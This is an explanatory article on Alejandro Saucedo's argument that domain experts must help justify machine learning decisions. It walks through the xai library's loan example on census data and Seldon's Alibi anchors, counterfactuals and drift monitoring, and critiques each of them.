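# Alejandro Saucedo on explaining machine learning models in production

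## Saucedo's argument that explanation needs domain experts, 2017 to 2019

Alejandro Saucedo is a software engineer who works on machine learning in production, where organisations run models on live data to make or support decisions. Since the late 2010s he has argued that engineers cannot account for such a model's decisions with software alone, and that domain experts, who know the field in which the model operates, have to help build it and check its output. These experts might be lawyers or loan officers, and need not know anything about machine learning. Saucedo made the argument as Chief Scientist of the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, which calls this position "explainability by justification".

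The argument draws on Saucedo's earlier legal work. Before joining the Institute, he led a department that used machine learning to automate regulatory compliance. *Case Study*, a profile by NumFOCUS, a charity that supports open-source scientific software, describes him working directly with lawyers to turn their expertise into features and models. A feature is an input to a model, such as the length of a contract clause. In 2019 EuroPython's *Alejandro Saucedo*, a conference biography, listed him as Head of Deployed Engineering at Eigen Technologies, with earlier posts at Bloomberg and Hack Partners. By 2020, according to that year's EuroPython biography, he was directing machine learning engineering at Seldon Technologies, a London company that makes software for deploying and monitoring models. Saucedo (2025), in *MLOps 2025*, gives his present post as Director of Engineering, Science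 and Product at the online retailer Zalando. He also advises the United Nations and the European Commission as an AI expert, sits on the board of the Association for Computing Machinery, and is now the Institute's Scientific Adviser.

Volunteers, including machine learning engineers, policy-makers and professors, lead the Institute, according to LF AI Foundation's *The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning Joins LF AI* (2019). The body has since renamed itself the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety and dates its founding to 2017, while NumFOCUS gives January 2018. Its founders thought there was already plenty of high-level talk about AI ethics but very little understanding of the infrastructure and processes that would put it into practice. Saucedo complained in an early interview, DataIQ's *Instituting ethical standards in AI*, that people were "pushing stuff because they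 read a tutorial on Medium", the blogging site. He blamed most of the harm on poor practice and very little on malice.

### Black boxes and explanations

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the examples well enough. Some trained models, such as a short list of if-then rules, are still easy to read. But a neural network may have millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why a given input led to a given output. Engineers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't easily follow the steps between them.

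A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many such methods change the model's inputs, record how its outputs change, and infer which inputs mattered, without examining the model's internals. Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about how the model produced the output.

Suppose a law firm has a model that sorts contract clauses into those a lawyer should check and those that can pass. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all clauses, and might show that it relies mostly on clause length. One way to test this is to shuffle the lengths at random and measure how far the model's score falls. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the model flagged an indemnity that sets no limit on liability. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for local explanations. LIME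 makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the predictions. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

A global explanation is a poor guide to any individual decision, because an input that hardly matters on average can still determine the result in one case. A client who wants to know why a clause went unchecked needs a local explanation. Neither kind of explanation establishes whether a reason is a good one. A method can show that clause length drove the result, but whether length is a sensible reason to skip a lawyer's check is a legal question.

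### The third principle

The Institute first addressed that gap in one of its eight principles for machine learning. Sharing4Good's copy of the original text, *The 8 machine learning principles*, lists human augmentation, bias evaluation, explainability by justification, reproducible operations, a displacement strategy for workers whose tasks a system takes over, practical accuracy, trust by privacy, and data risk awareness. Each is a first-person pledge. In the third, the signatory promises to use "tools and processes" to keep improving the transparency and explainability of machine learning systems "where reasonable". The list probably dates from 2018, since Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that the Institute created the public repository for its website and principles on 2 March that year.

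The pledge doesn't mention domain experts, and the word "justification" appears only in its title. The reasoning is in the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *AI-RFX Procurement Framework v1.0*, a set of templates to help organisations buying a machine learning system tell capable suppliers from bad ones. Ecosyste.ms dates the framework's repository to 14 November 2018. The section on explainability starts from an analogy with domain experts, who defend a conclusion by offering a "justifiable" explanation, not by pointing to the neurons that fired. A buyer should therefore look for a justifiable level of reasoning about "the end-to-end process around and within the algorithm", rather than an account of every weight in a model. The scrutiny needed depends on how critical the use is and how much feedback humans can analyse.

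The framework then sets a standard. A supplier must make a reasonable case that its system, or its system together with a human, can justify a final decision at least as well as a domain expert would. The supplier must also measure the current level of justification, in numbers, as a benchmark. Seven questions follow:

- Does the supplier keep audit trails of the data that went through its models, in a form people can read?
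- Can it assess how important each input is?
- Can it explain how inputs affect results, where the use calls for justification?
- Does it apply techniques such as SHAP and LIME to its more complex models?
- Can it work with domain experts to turn their knowledge into features?
- Does it document its explainability processes?
- Do the staff involved understand machine learning, and do domain experts take part where reasonable?

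Only two of the seven questions concern domain experts. The rest cover software, records and technical skill, so a supplier with good tools and no lawyer could answer most of them well. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety addressed this in its 2026 rewrite, *Explainability by Justification*, which states that explainability does not come from tooling alone.

A more serious weakness is that neither the framework nor the original pledge defines "justification" or "justifiable". The analogy with the expert rules out a weight-by-weight account as the standard but doesn't provide a good alternative. An explanation could count as justifiable because it is true of the model, because it gives a sound reason for the decision, or because a competent professional would accept it. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, since a professional may accept a plausible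 reason that had nothing to do with the output. Without a definition, it is also unclear what the supplier should measure when it benchmarks justification "from a quantitative perspective".

### The argument in five steps

In interviews, Saucedo explains much of the reasoning that the framework leaves out. The fullest interview is with BusinessCloud, a British technology news site. The interview is undated, but it gives his title at Seldon, so it probably dates from the second half of 2019 or later. The NumFOCUS profile is also undated, but it mentions a talk he gave at the PyData London conference in 2019. Combined, the two sources give an argument in five steps.

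1. Data alone does not settle which decisions are acceptable. A model learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in its training examples, and those examples may record unfair decisions.
2. A single data scientist does not have the full picture, and so should not have to decide alone which patterns a model may act on.
3. Domain experts can supply some of what is missing, by shaping the features and by reviewing the output.
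4. If a process leaves no room for a human to review it, the organisation should ask whether to automate it at all.
5. The amount of expert involvement and governance should match the system's potential impact.

The first step rests on the view, stated in the Institute's framework, that every non-trivial decision carries some bias. A model must favour some answers over others to be useful, so the practical task is to separate desired bias from undesired bias, which the data doesn't label. Errors require a similar judgement. In the process that Saucedo described to NumFOCUS, a team asks whether a false positive does more damage than a false negative before it chooses its measure of success. If false alarms are worse, the team may choose precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct. If missed cases are worse, it may choose recall, the share of real cases that the model catches.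 In the contract example, a lawyer knows that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time while a miss could result in a lawsuit for the client, but this information isn't in a table of past clauses.

On the second step, Saucedo told BusinessCloud that an ethical question of this size "shouldn't fall onto the shoulders of a single data scientist", whose decision could affect people across generations. He also raised fairness to staff, telling NumFOCUS that if an organisation assigns responsibility in advance, a junior data scientist does not take the blame for an accident that other people's choices made possible.

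In the third step, a lawyer helps to build Saucedo's example, a legal AI, by guiding the system and reviewing its output for nuances as small as which words have capital letters. In many contracts a capital letter marks a defined term, so "Confidential Information" has the meaning given in the definitions clause, while "confidential information" may mean something else. Engineers often convert text to lower case before giving it to a model, because capitals seem irrelevant, and this erases the distinction. A lawyer would object, and could propose a feature that records whether a clause uses a term the contract never defines, then review the output later. The Institute proposed extending CRISP-DM, a standard sequence of stages for data projects, so that domain experts take part in data analysis, model evaluation and the monitoring of the live system, and give what Saucedo called "the green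 flag".

Saucedo's fourth step is to ask, "Should you even be automating that process?" He allows that the answer may be yes, provided an ethics board or similar structure approves the use. For most systems he recommends automating part of the work and leaving the rest to people. In NumFOCUS's version, the model handles the cases on which its confidence is 80 per cent or higher, and a person takes the others. This sends the doubtful cases to a person only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and a model that has thoroughly learned an unfair pattern will be confident about it.

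The fifth step is proportion, which means that not every system needs a committee. A system that predicts legal sentences needs more governance than a prototype with a single test user. Saucedo (2022) later drew the same contrast between film recommendations and loan approvals in *Principles for Responsible AI*, and suggested that an underwriter help review the loans. This approach depends on someone judging a system's impact correctly before launch, when there is the least evidence.

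The argument is weakest between its second step and its third, because a data scientist's lack of the full picture does not show that a domain expert has it. A lawyer knows the law and the client's interests but may know little about the people on the other side of the contract. Worse, where the training data records unfair decisions, domain experts often made them. Having the same profession review the model helps only if experts judge better when they reflect on a pattern than they did case by case. That is plausible, since a bias invisible in one file can be obvious across ten thousand, but it needs evidence. Saucedo also wants outside regulation, because he thinks good ethics does not remove blind spots.

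He concedes that his approach is "slow and painful" but says it works where the quick fix fails. He also told NumFOCUS that the Institute's process had improved interpretability and governance across data science projects. He does not compare projects that involved experts with projects that did not in either interview, so the only evidence for these claims is his testimony as an experienced practitioner.

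### Understanding a model and answering for it

Saucedo argues that a model is easier to understand when experts design its features, and that when an expert reviews its output, someone with the relevant knowledge is accountable for the decision. These two claims are easy to confuse because the lawyer in Saucedo's example both designs features and reviews output.

If the firm's contract checker simply adds up points for each of ten features a lawyer chose, anyone can see why it let a clause through. The model stays just as easy to understand if the firm runs it overnight, with nobody reading the results and nobody responsible for mistakes. Readable features also don't guarantee a readable model. If the firm feeds the same ten into a large neural network, each input keeps its plain meaning, but it becomes hard to see how the network combines them.

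Accountability can also exist without understanding. Suppose a neural network reads the raw contract text, and no lawyer helped design it. A solicitor then reads every clause, flagged or not, checks the network's output against the contract and signs off. The solicitor can give reasons for each decision and the client knows whom to hold responsible, but nobody has learned why the network flagged the clauses it did.

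The Institute's framework permits this second arrangement. Its standard applies to the system or to the system "+ human", so an opaque model may meet it if a human can justify every decision. The framework's question about how inputs affect results lists a lack of human review as one reason to require an explanation, which implies that review can partly replace an explanation. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, draws a related distinction between explaining the process behind a system, which means showing that the people who built and deployed it acted responsibly, and explaining an outcome, which means making clear the reasoning behind a particular result. Expert review is mainly evidence of a sound process.

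How far review can replace understanding depends on whether the reviewer can check the answer independently. The solicitor can check it against the contract, but a judge who receives a predicted risk of reoffending can't check it against an event that lies in the future. Without some explanation of what influenced the prediction, the judge can only trust it or ignore it. Saucedo's sentencing system poses much the same difficulty, since no document shows what the right sentence would have been.

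## The xai library and the loan-approval example, 2019

Saucedo demonstrated his argument in 2019 at PyData London, a conference for people who analyse data in the Python programming language. He used the task of automating a company's loan approvals to show where unfair bias can enter a model and when a domain expert should review the work. Much of the code came from xai, a free Python library that the Institute had begun releasing that January.

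In the abstract of his talk, *A practical guide towards algorithmic bias and explainability in machine learning*, Saucedo splits undesired bias into "a-priori societal bias" and "a-posteriori statistical bias". He doesn't define the terms there, but the first seems to mean bias that exists before a project starts, and the second bias that the team adds. For example, a bank that has turned women down for loans for decades has societal bias in its records. If its engineers train a model on one branch's records and then use it in every branch, they add statistical bias.

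Saucedo thinks some bias is unavoidable, so he asks the team to bring the model as close as possible to its objectives, and the objectives as close as possible to the "ideal solution". Engineers can measure how well a model meets its objectives, but they need help from people who know lending to judge whether a bank has chosen the right ones. The talk's three steps are therefore the stages at which the Institute wanted experts involved: data analysis, model evaluation and production monitoring.

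### What the loan data records

The library comes with a table of data on 32,561 people. Its columns include age, education, marital status, occupation, ethnicity, gender and weekly hours of work, and the last column is named "loan". NumFOCUS describes the table as a set of loan applications, with twice as many from men as from women and a much lower approval rate for women.

The loan-approval example uses census data, not loan applications. According to the Institute for Ethical AI & ML's *Welcome to the XAI docs*, the library's documentation, the loading function takes the "adult census dataset" and renames its target column "loan" for use in the examples. The original column records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so an "approved" applicant is someone who earned more than that. The table has no information on whether anyone repaid a debt.

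This doesn't matter much for learning how the functions work, but it means the example can't support any conclusion about lending. The gap between men and women is in income, and a lender's prejudice played no part in it. The data also can't be used to check whether a model rejects creditworthy women, because it doesn't record who was creditworthy. *Credit Loan Decisions*, from Fairlearn, another open-source fairness project, handles the same problem more openly. It uses missed credit card payments in place of loan defaults and identifies them as a proxy.

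The example supports Saucedo's position more strongly than he seems to have intended. A loan officer would probably have noticed the problem at once, since the table has no loan amounts, existing debts or credit histories. No function in xai could have detected it, because they all treat the label as correct.

### Checking and resampling the data

Data analysis starts with `imbalance_plot`, which counts the rows for each value of a column or each combination of values across several columns. It first groups the values in numeric columns, such as age, into ranges. Combining gender with loan gives four groups, and approved women are the smallest group.

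The `balance` function can then change the group sizes by repeating rows from small groups (upsampling) or discarding rows from large ones (downsampling). When the user sets upsampling to 0.8, the function raises every group to at least 80 per cent of the size of the largest. If the largest group had 1,000 people and there were 100 approved women, each of those women would appear about eight times. Mistakes on them would then count more during training, but the model would still have data on only 100 approved women.

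Resampling also changes the base rate, which here is the share of people whom the data marks as approved. *Handling Imbalanced Data*, a textbook chapter that covers credit models, describes this as replacing the real distribution with a synthetic one. The model's probabilities shift as a result. If a team resamples at random within the approved and rejected groups, it can correct them by working in odds, the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection:

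real odds = model's odds × (real base odds ÷ resampled base odds)

As an invented example, suppose a bank approves 10 per cent of women and its engineers resample the data until half the women in it are approved. Resampling raises the base odds of approval from 1:9 to 1:1, so the model's odds must be divided by 9 to correct for it. If the model predicts a probability of 0.80 for a woman, the odds are 4:1 before correction and 4:9 after, which makes her real probability of approval about 0.31.

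Deleting the gender column may not prevent gender bias, because other columns can stand in for it. The `correlations` function helps find these columns by drawing a tree that places columns that vary together on neighbouring branches. In the census data, the "relationship" column contains the values "Husband" and "Wife", so a model can recover the gender of most married people without a gender column. Two columns can also reveal a protected attribute together when neither does alone, and a tree built by comparing columns in pairs may miss this. The documentation doesn't help users judge how far to trust the tree, because its entry for `correlations` mostly repeats the text for `balance`.

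Someone who knows lending and the law on it has to decide whether the model should use a column, because a correlation alone doesn't settle the question. Weekly hours of work, for example, may vary with gender and still be a fair thing for a lender to consider.

The last function in this step, `balanced_train_test_split`, sets aside rows for testing the model. In the example it puts 300 people from each of the four groups into the test set. A random test set might contain very few approved women, and the model's score on them would be mostly noise. Even with 300 people per group, if the model correctly approves about 80 per cent of the people it should approve, a difference of up to six percentage points between men and women could easily be chance.

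The equal groups also make some scores misleading. If a model approves 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, 89 per cent of its approvals will be correct on a test set where half the people are qualified. At a bank where one applicant in ten is qualified, only 47 per cent would be correct.

The library's own usage example also contains a mistake. It appears in the Institute for Ethical AI & ML's *XAI*, the library's page on the Python package index PyPI, and takes its training and test rows from a table that has already been through `balance`. The documentation says that the split "should be done pre-balancing". If the team repeats rows first, copies of the same person can land in both the training set and the test set, and the test score then partly reflects memorization.

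### Comparing the model's results across groups

In the second step, Saucedo trained a small neural network. Ecosyste.ms' *A practical guide towards explainability and bias evaluation in machine learning*, a copy of the talk's notebook with its code and output, gives a validation accuracy of 0.857. A comment in the notebook describes the training data as "newly balanced", but the code uses an earlier split, so balancing did not affect this result.

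An accuracy of 85.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that rejected everyone would score about 76 per cent, the share of people in the census data who earned $50,000 or less. A model could also reach 85.7 per cent while failing completely on one group. Among 1,000 hypothetical applicants, for example, 670 are men and 330 are women, and 33 of the women should be approved. A model that rejects every woman is right about 297 of them. If it is also right about 560 of the men, its overall accuracy is 85.7 per cent.

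Splitting accuracy by gender would hide the problem further, because this model is correct for 90 per cent of the women and only 84 per cent of the men. Recall, which here is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves, reveals the problem because it is zero for women. Saucedo told NumFOCUS that the model in his example also "learns to reject all loans from women", because that gives it the highest accuracy.

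The `metrics_plot` function charts recall, precision, accuracy and several other measures side by side for each group. Another function, `roc_plot`, draws a ROC curve for each group. The curve plots the share of qualified applicants the model approves against the share of unqualified applicants it approves, as the team lowers the probability needed for approval. If the women's curve lies below the men's, the model ranks women less accurately, and a different cut-off won't fix that. If the curves match but the approval rates differ, the cut-off may be the cause. The talk's notebook loses most of this information because it gives `roc_plot` the model's final yes-or-no decisions instead of its probabilities, which leaves only one real point on each curve. The library's own example uses the probabilities.

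A team that finds a gap still has to find out why it exists. Hall (2019), in a notebook on testing credit models for disparate impact, warns that such comparisons neither fix a disparity nor identify its source, although US lenders use them and regulators accept them. Low recall for women might come from too few women in the training data, in which case the bank should collect more data about women. It might also come from unfair past decisions, in which case more records of such decisions would only reinforce the pattern. The chart would look the same in both cases, but a loan officer who remembers how the bank made those decisions could help to tell them apart.

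### Permutation feature importance

The `feature_importance` function measures how much the model relies on each column, with the same shuffling test as in the contract example. Permutation feature importance is the fall in the model's score on the test data, averaged over several shuffles of the column:

importance of a column = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) ÷ K

Here s is the original score, s₁ to s_K are the scores after each shuffle, and K is the number of shuffles. The library uses ten shuffles by default. The talk's notebook uses one, which is faster but makes the result depend more on chance.

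In one run of the library's example, on the balanced test set of 1,200 people, shuffling marital status lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, or about 79 correct predictions. Shuffling gender lowered it by less than 0.1 points, or one prediction.

The result doesn't establish that the model ignores gender. When two columns carry much of the same information, the model can rely on one while the other is shuffled, so both may look unimportant. Here, the "relationship" column still identifies husbands and wives after the gender column is shuffled. Shuffling also creates impossible records, such as male wives, and the model's predictions for them mean little. Another explanation for gender's low importance in this run is that the team had already balanced the data by gender and loan, which removed most of the link between the two. A better test would shuffle gender, relationship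 and marital status together and measure the combined fall in performance.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The library's last major function, `smile_imbalance`, helps a team decide which cases a person should review. It sorts predictions into bands by the probability the model gave them and charts how many in each band were right and wrong. On the library's web page, *XAI*, the Institute for Ethical AI & ML says the function is meant to show the benefits of "adding manual review on probability thresholds".

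In the published example, `threshold` is 0.75 and `manual_review` is 0.375. The documentation lists both settings without explaining them. The meaning of `threshold` is fairly clear from another function, `convert_probs`, which turns probabilities above a threshold into approvals. `manual_review` is harder to interpret. It could be the lower limit of a range, with a person reviewing every case between 0.375 and 0.75. It could also be a distance on either side of the threshold, but then a person would review every case above 0.375, including every approval. The first reading seems more likely, and the invented example below assumes it.

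| Model's probability | Applications | Model's decision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | 500 | Reject | 460 | 40 |
| 0.375 to 0.75 | 200 | Reject | 110 | 90 |
| Above 0.75 | 300 | Approve | 270 | 30 |

The model alone gets 840 of the 1,000 applications right. If a loan officer takes over the 200 in the middle band, the model decides the other 800 and gets 730 of them right, or 91 per cent. If r is the share of reviewed cases that the officer gets right, the total is 730 + 200r. An officer who is right 80 per cent of the time raises the total to 890, so the bank pays for 200 reviews and avoids 50 mistakes. An officer who is right less than 55 per cent of the time makes the system less accurate than the model alone.

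The function can't estimate r, because it has no data on reviewers. It may also overstate the benefit of manual review, since a threshold of 0.75 makes the model reject many people to whom it assigns a better than even chance of qualifying. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might correct some of the 90 wrong rejections without any reviewers.

The method also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80 per cent of the applicants given a probability of 0.8 qualify. Resampling can destroy this property. For example, the model would automatically approve the woman whose 0.80 was really 0.31, when she should have been a clear rejection. Liu (2026) concludes in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that correcting imbalance also degrades the calibration of models that combine many decision trees. A team that uses `balance` and then `smile_imbalance`, as the library's example does, should therefore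 correct the probabilities in between.

The Institute lists `smile_imbalance` as the only function for production monitoring, the third step. The function needs the correct answer for every case, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This makes it more useful for planning a review process before launch than for monitoring a live system. Saucedo turned to software from Seldon for the part of his talk on live systems.

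### Releases and upkeep

The xai library has gone without updates for most of its life. Ecosyste.ms' *XAI* dates the code repository to 11 January 2019. Saucedo's package record, *XAI*, lists three releases in the next two days and another, version 0.0.5, that April. The documentation for 0.0.4 describes the library as an alpha, or early test version, that will be "quite unstable". According to *xai*, the software security company Snyk's page on the package, version 0.1.0 followed on 30 October 2021, and then there were no releases for four years.

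In November 2024, the unresolved reports in Ecosyste.ms' *EthicalML/xai issues and pull requests* included trouble installing the library on Python 3.11 and a complaint that one of its curve functions returned the wrong data. Another library, Data Science Utils, has a rewritten version of xai's probability chart that leaves out the manual review setting. Its *Visualize Accuracy Grouped by Probability* gives xai's "lack of maintenance" as the reason for the rewrite.

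Version 0.3.0 came out on 29 November 2025, according to GitPedia's *Xai*, a page generated from the repository's data. That version was still the latest in June 2026. Its usage guide covers the same functions as the guide for 0.1.0, and the main visible change is new installation instructions. The documentation is older, and its opening examples call functions, such as `show_imbalance`, that its reference list omits. In August 2026 the Institute's website still labelled the library an alpha, more than seven years after the first release.

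## Alibi and the explanation of live predictions, 2019 to 2025

The last part of Saucedo's 2019 talk covered models that already make live decisions. He used two products from Seldon: Alibi, a Python library that explains predictions, and Seldon Core, which runs models as services that other programs can call over a network. Alibi can help a bank explain to a single applicant why it turned her down, whereas the xai library mostly compares groups of people.

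*Alibi Explain* (2021), by Klaise, Van Looveren, Giovanni Vacanti and Alexandru Coca, presented the library to researchers. All four did the work at Seldon. Saucedo appears in the paper only as a co-author of Seldon Core. An older list of contributors to Seldon's *alibi* code repository has 22 accounts, none of them his. As far as these records show, his part was to teach people to use Alibi.

The version of Alibi described in the paper has eight explanation methods: anchors, two kinds of counterfactual explanation, accumulated local effects, the contrastive explanation method, integrated gradients and two forms of SHAP.

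### How an anchor works

An anchor is an if-then rule that, when it holds, almost always keeps the model's prediction the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, defined the method with two quantities. Let f be the model, x the applicant, A a rule that is true of her, and z an altered applicant made by changing some of her details:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), among altered applicants who satisfy A

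coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A, among all altered applicants

The user sets a precision threshold, τ, and the method looks for the rule with the widest coverage that meets it. Nobody can compute the precision exactly without trying every possible applicant, so the method estimates it and accepts a small risk of error, δ:

maximise coverage(A), subject to: probability that precision(A) ≥ τ is at least 1 − δ

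Without the coverage term, the method could list every detail of the applicant. That rule would have perfect precision but would apply to almost nobody else and explain very little.

The search builds a rule one condition at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. It makes a candidate rule from each of the applicant's details, such as "Marital Status = Separated".
3. It generates altered applicants who satisfy each candidate, asks the model to predict them, and counts how many get the original prediction. For tables, Alibi holds the rule's columns fixed and fills the others from the training data.
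4. It keeps the most precise candidate. If that rule meets the threshold, the search ends. Otherwise it adds another condition and samples again.

Testing every candidate equally would waste queries on poor ones, so the algorithm keeps a range of plausible precisions for each. It draws new samples for the apparent best candidate and the closest alternative until it can tell which is more precise. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidates at each stage. Seldon's published search code keeps one by default, which is faster but prevents the search from recovering from a poor early choice.

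The code also applies the threshold less strictly than the definition does. With τ at 0.95, a rule passes if its measured precision is at least 0.95 and the bottom of its plausible range is above 0.90. If no rule passes, Alibi returns the best one that failed, according to Seldon's *Anchors*, the method's documentation. All the rules can fail because Alibi sorts numeric columns into ranges, and a range may be too wide to isolate the cases that matter. An anchor's precision is therefore worth checking before passing the anchor on to a customer.

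Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people to predict a model. They showed 26 students some predictions, including ones from a model trained on the census data that Saucedo used, and asked them to predict more or answer "I don't know". After one anchor, students were right about the census model every time they gave an answer, compared with 68 per cent of the time after one LIME explanation. But they answered only 43 per cent of the time with an anchor, compared with 89 per cent with LIME. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87 per cent for anchors and 90 per cent for LIME. The students only had to predict the model's decisions, so the study did not test whether anchors help people judge them.

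### One applicant's anchor

Saucedo's applicant is a separated woman of 52 who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. The model is a random forest that averages the predictions of 50 decision trees, trained on the same census data as before. In Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notebook, the model gave her a 0.86 probability of rejection.

Saucedo then asked for an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.95. The answer includes figures for each stage of the search:

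| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Marital Status = Separated | 0.900 | 0.182 |
| Marital Status = Separated AND Sex = Female | 0.963 | 0.108 |

The first condition alone was not enough, so the search added the second and stopped. The final rule applies to about 11 per cent of people in the data, and the model rejected about 96 per cent of the altered applicants who satisfied it.

Another run in the same notebook, for the same applicant and the same trained forest, returned a longer rule: "Marital Status = Separated AND Sex = Female AND Capital Gain <= 0.00", with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.10. The two runs drew different random samples. If the shorter rule's true precision were 0.96, its measured precision in a sample of 200 altered applicants would still fall below 0.95 about 18 per cent of the time, and the search would then add a condition. The answer lists nine altered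 applicants who satisfied the shorter rule but whom the model approved. Three of them had capital gains of more than $14,000, which made capital gains an obvious candidate for the added condition.

A fixed random seed makes Alibi's image explainer give the same result on repeat runs, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers package*, and the explainer for tables has the same setting. A seed would let an auditor reproduce the bank's explanation, but whether that explanation had two conditions or three would still depend on the seed the bank picked. Running the explainer several times and checking which conditions recur would be more informative.

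Neither rule shows that the model would have approved her if she were a man. An anchor gives conditions that are enough to keep the prediction, and other conditions might be enough too. The model also rejected 90 per cent of altered applicants who shared only her marital status. Even with no conditions, the figure would probably be high, because about three quarters of the people in the data belong to the rejected class.

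Some of the altered applicants could not exist. Judging by the number codes in the answer, several have "Separated" as their marital status and "Husband" or "Wife" as their relationship. The measured precision therefore depends partly on the model's predictions for impossible applicants. Shuffling columns in xai creates a similar problem, producing men listed as wives.

The anchor is still a useful warning, because gender is one of the two conditions that settle a woman's application here, though it hardly mattered when xai's own example measured permutation feature importance. The two examples use different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a team that had seen only the global result might not have investigated further.

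US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, so a bank's lawyer would want to know why the rule contains both. The lawyer would have to find out whether the model uses these columns directly and whether it should have them. A loan officer could check whether there were sound financial reasons to reject the separated women the model turned down.

### Counterfactual explanations

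A rejected applicant may care less about the rule that held her in place than about what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Klaise and colleagues credit the method to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose search looks for an altered applicant, x′, that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's probability of approval, y′ is the probability the user wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

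As an invented example, suppose the applicant's probability of approval is 0.14 and the target is 0.50. One change has a distance of 0.5 and raises the probability to 0.30. A larger change has a distance of 1.2 and raises it to 0.50. With λ at 10, the smaller change scores 0.9 and the larger one 1.2, so the method selects the smaller change, which leaves her rejected. With λ at 100, the scores are 4.5 and 1.2, so it selects the larger change. The method therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

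Saucedo's notebook defines counterfactuals but does not compute one for the applicant. The basic version would have suited her case badly because, according to the 2021 paper's table of methods, it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input and can't handle categories such as marital status. A random forest's output changes in jumps, and most of the loan table consists of categories. Seldon later added a version that works with such models and with categories, based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error.

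Even a correct counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it. "You would have been approved if you were married" could be true of the model, but no bank should send it as advice. Someone who knows lending has to decide which columns the search may change, by how much, and in which direction, because an applicant can reduce her debts but can't become younger.

### The explainer service

An explainer service is a program that runs beside a live model and explains its predictions on request. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes this pattern, in which the model and the explainer have separate network addresses. When the explainer receives a request, it sends altered copies of the case to the model and uses the resulting predictions to produce an explanation.

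Saucedo had built a version of this in 2019. He packaged the trained forest and deployed it with Seldon Core. He then gave Alibi a function that fetched predictions from the deployed model over the network instead of from the copy in his notebook, and packaged the explainer as a second service. The explainer needs no access to the model's internals, so a bank could use the same arrangement for a model it bought.

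In the notebook, the prediction took about 0.02 seconds and the explanation about one second, roughly 40 times as long. These timings are only a rough guide because they come from a small model on one machine. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. If most of the extra time is spent querying the model, explaining one prediction in 40 would about double the model's workload.

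The service's answer also has a `num_preds` field with the value 1,000,101. This is very unlikely to be a count of queries, though it looks like one, because a million predictions would hardly fit into one second. The number may come from Seldon's search code, which sets aside memory for a million samples at the start.

Klaise and colleagues offer two ways to handle the load. Seldon Core can start more copies of the model when requests increase, or the team can run a separate copy just for the explainer. A separate copy keeps explanations from slowing down the decisions customers are waiting for, but the team has to pay for it and keep it identical to the live model.

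Keeping track of versions also matters because a customer may ask for an explanation months after a decision, when the bank has already replaced the model and the explainer would query the new one. In Saucedo's example, the prediction includes the model's version number, but the explanation includes only the explainer's version number. A bank that wants to defend old decisions would have to store the model version with each decision and keep the old models available.

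### Outliers and drift

An explanation also becomes less reliable when the live data stops resembling the training data. Alibi's explainer creates altered applicants using training data stored when the team built the explainer. If the bank starts lending to students, the anchors' precision and coverage will still describe the old customers, even though the explainer queries the current model.

Alibi Detect, Seldon's sister library to Alibi, detects outliers and drift. An outlier is a single case unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with an income a hundred times the usual. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between the data and the right answer. Klaise and colleagues recommend statistical tests that compare recent inputs with the training data. For a numeric column, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between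 the two cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of past applicants were under 35 and 60 per cent of this month's are, the gap is at least 20 percentage points.

Testing every column produces false alarms. With 12 independent columns and a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each, at least one alarm would go off 46 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the rate by the number of columns, to about 0.4 per cent each, but this makes real changes harder to detect.

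These tests can run without delaying decisions. In the 2020 design, the model answers as usual while the system sends copies of each request and response to separate detectors, which can shut down when there is no traffic.

A drift alarm does not show that the model has become less accurate. A rise in young applicants may not reduce accuracy if the model handles them well. In a recession, however, the same kinds of people may apply but default more often, and no test on the inputs would detect the change. Klaise and colleagues call the link between such signals and actual performance an open research topic. They also say that setting alarm thresholds takes domain knowledge, which supports Saucedo's view that experts should stay involved after launch.

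### How far practice has followed

*MLOps* (2024), an interview study of industrial firms, found that they commonly monitored their models but used explainability tools less. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 77 per cent monitored live systems. Explainability made up 4 per cent of the priorities they chose, compared with 12 per cent for model performance. Some used Alibi Detect to check for drift. The most common complaint about monitoring was the extra work, including false alarms.

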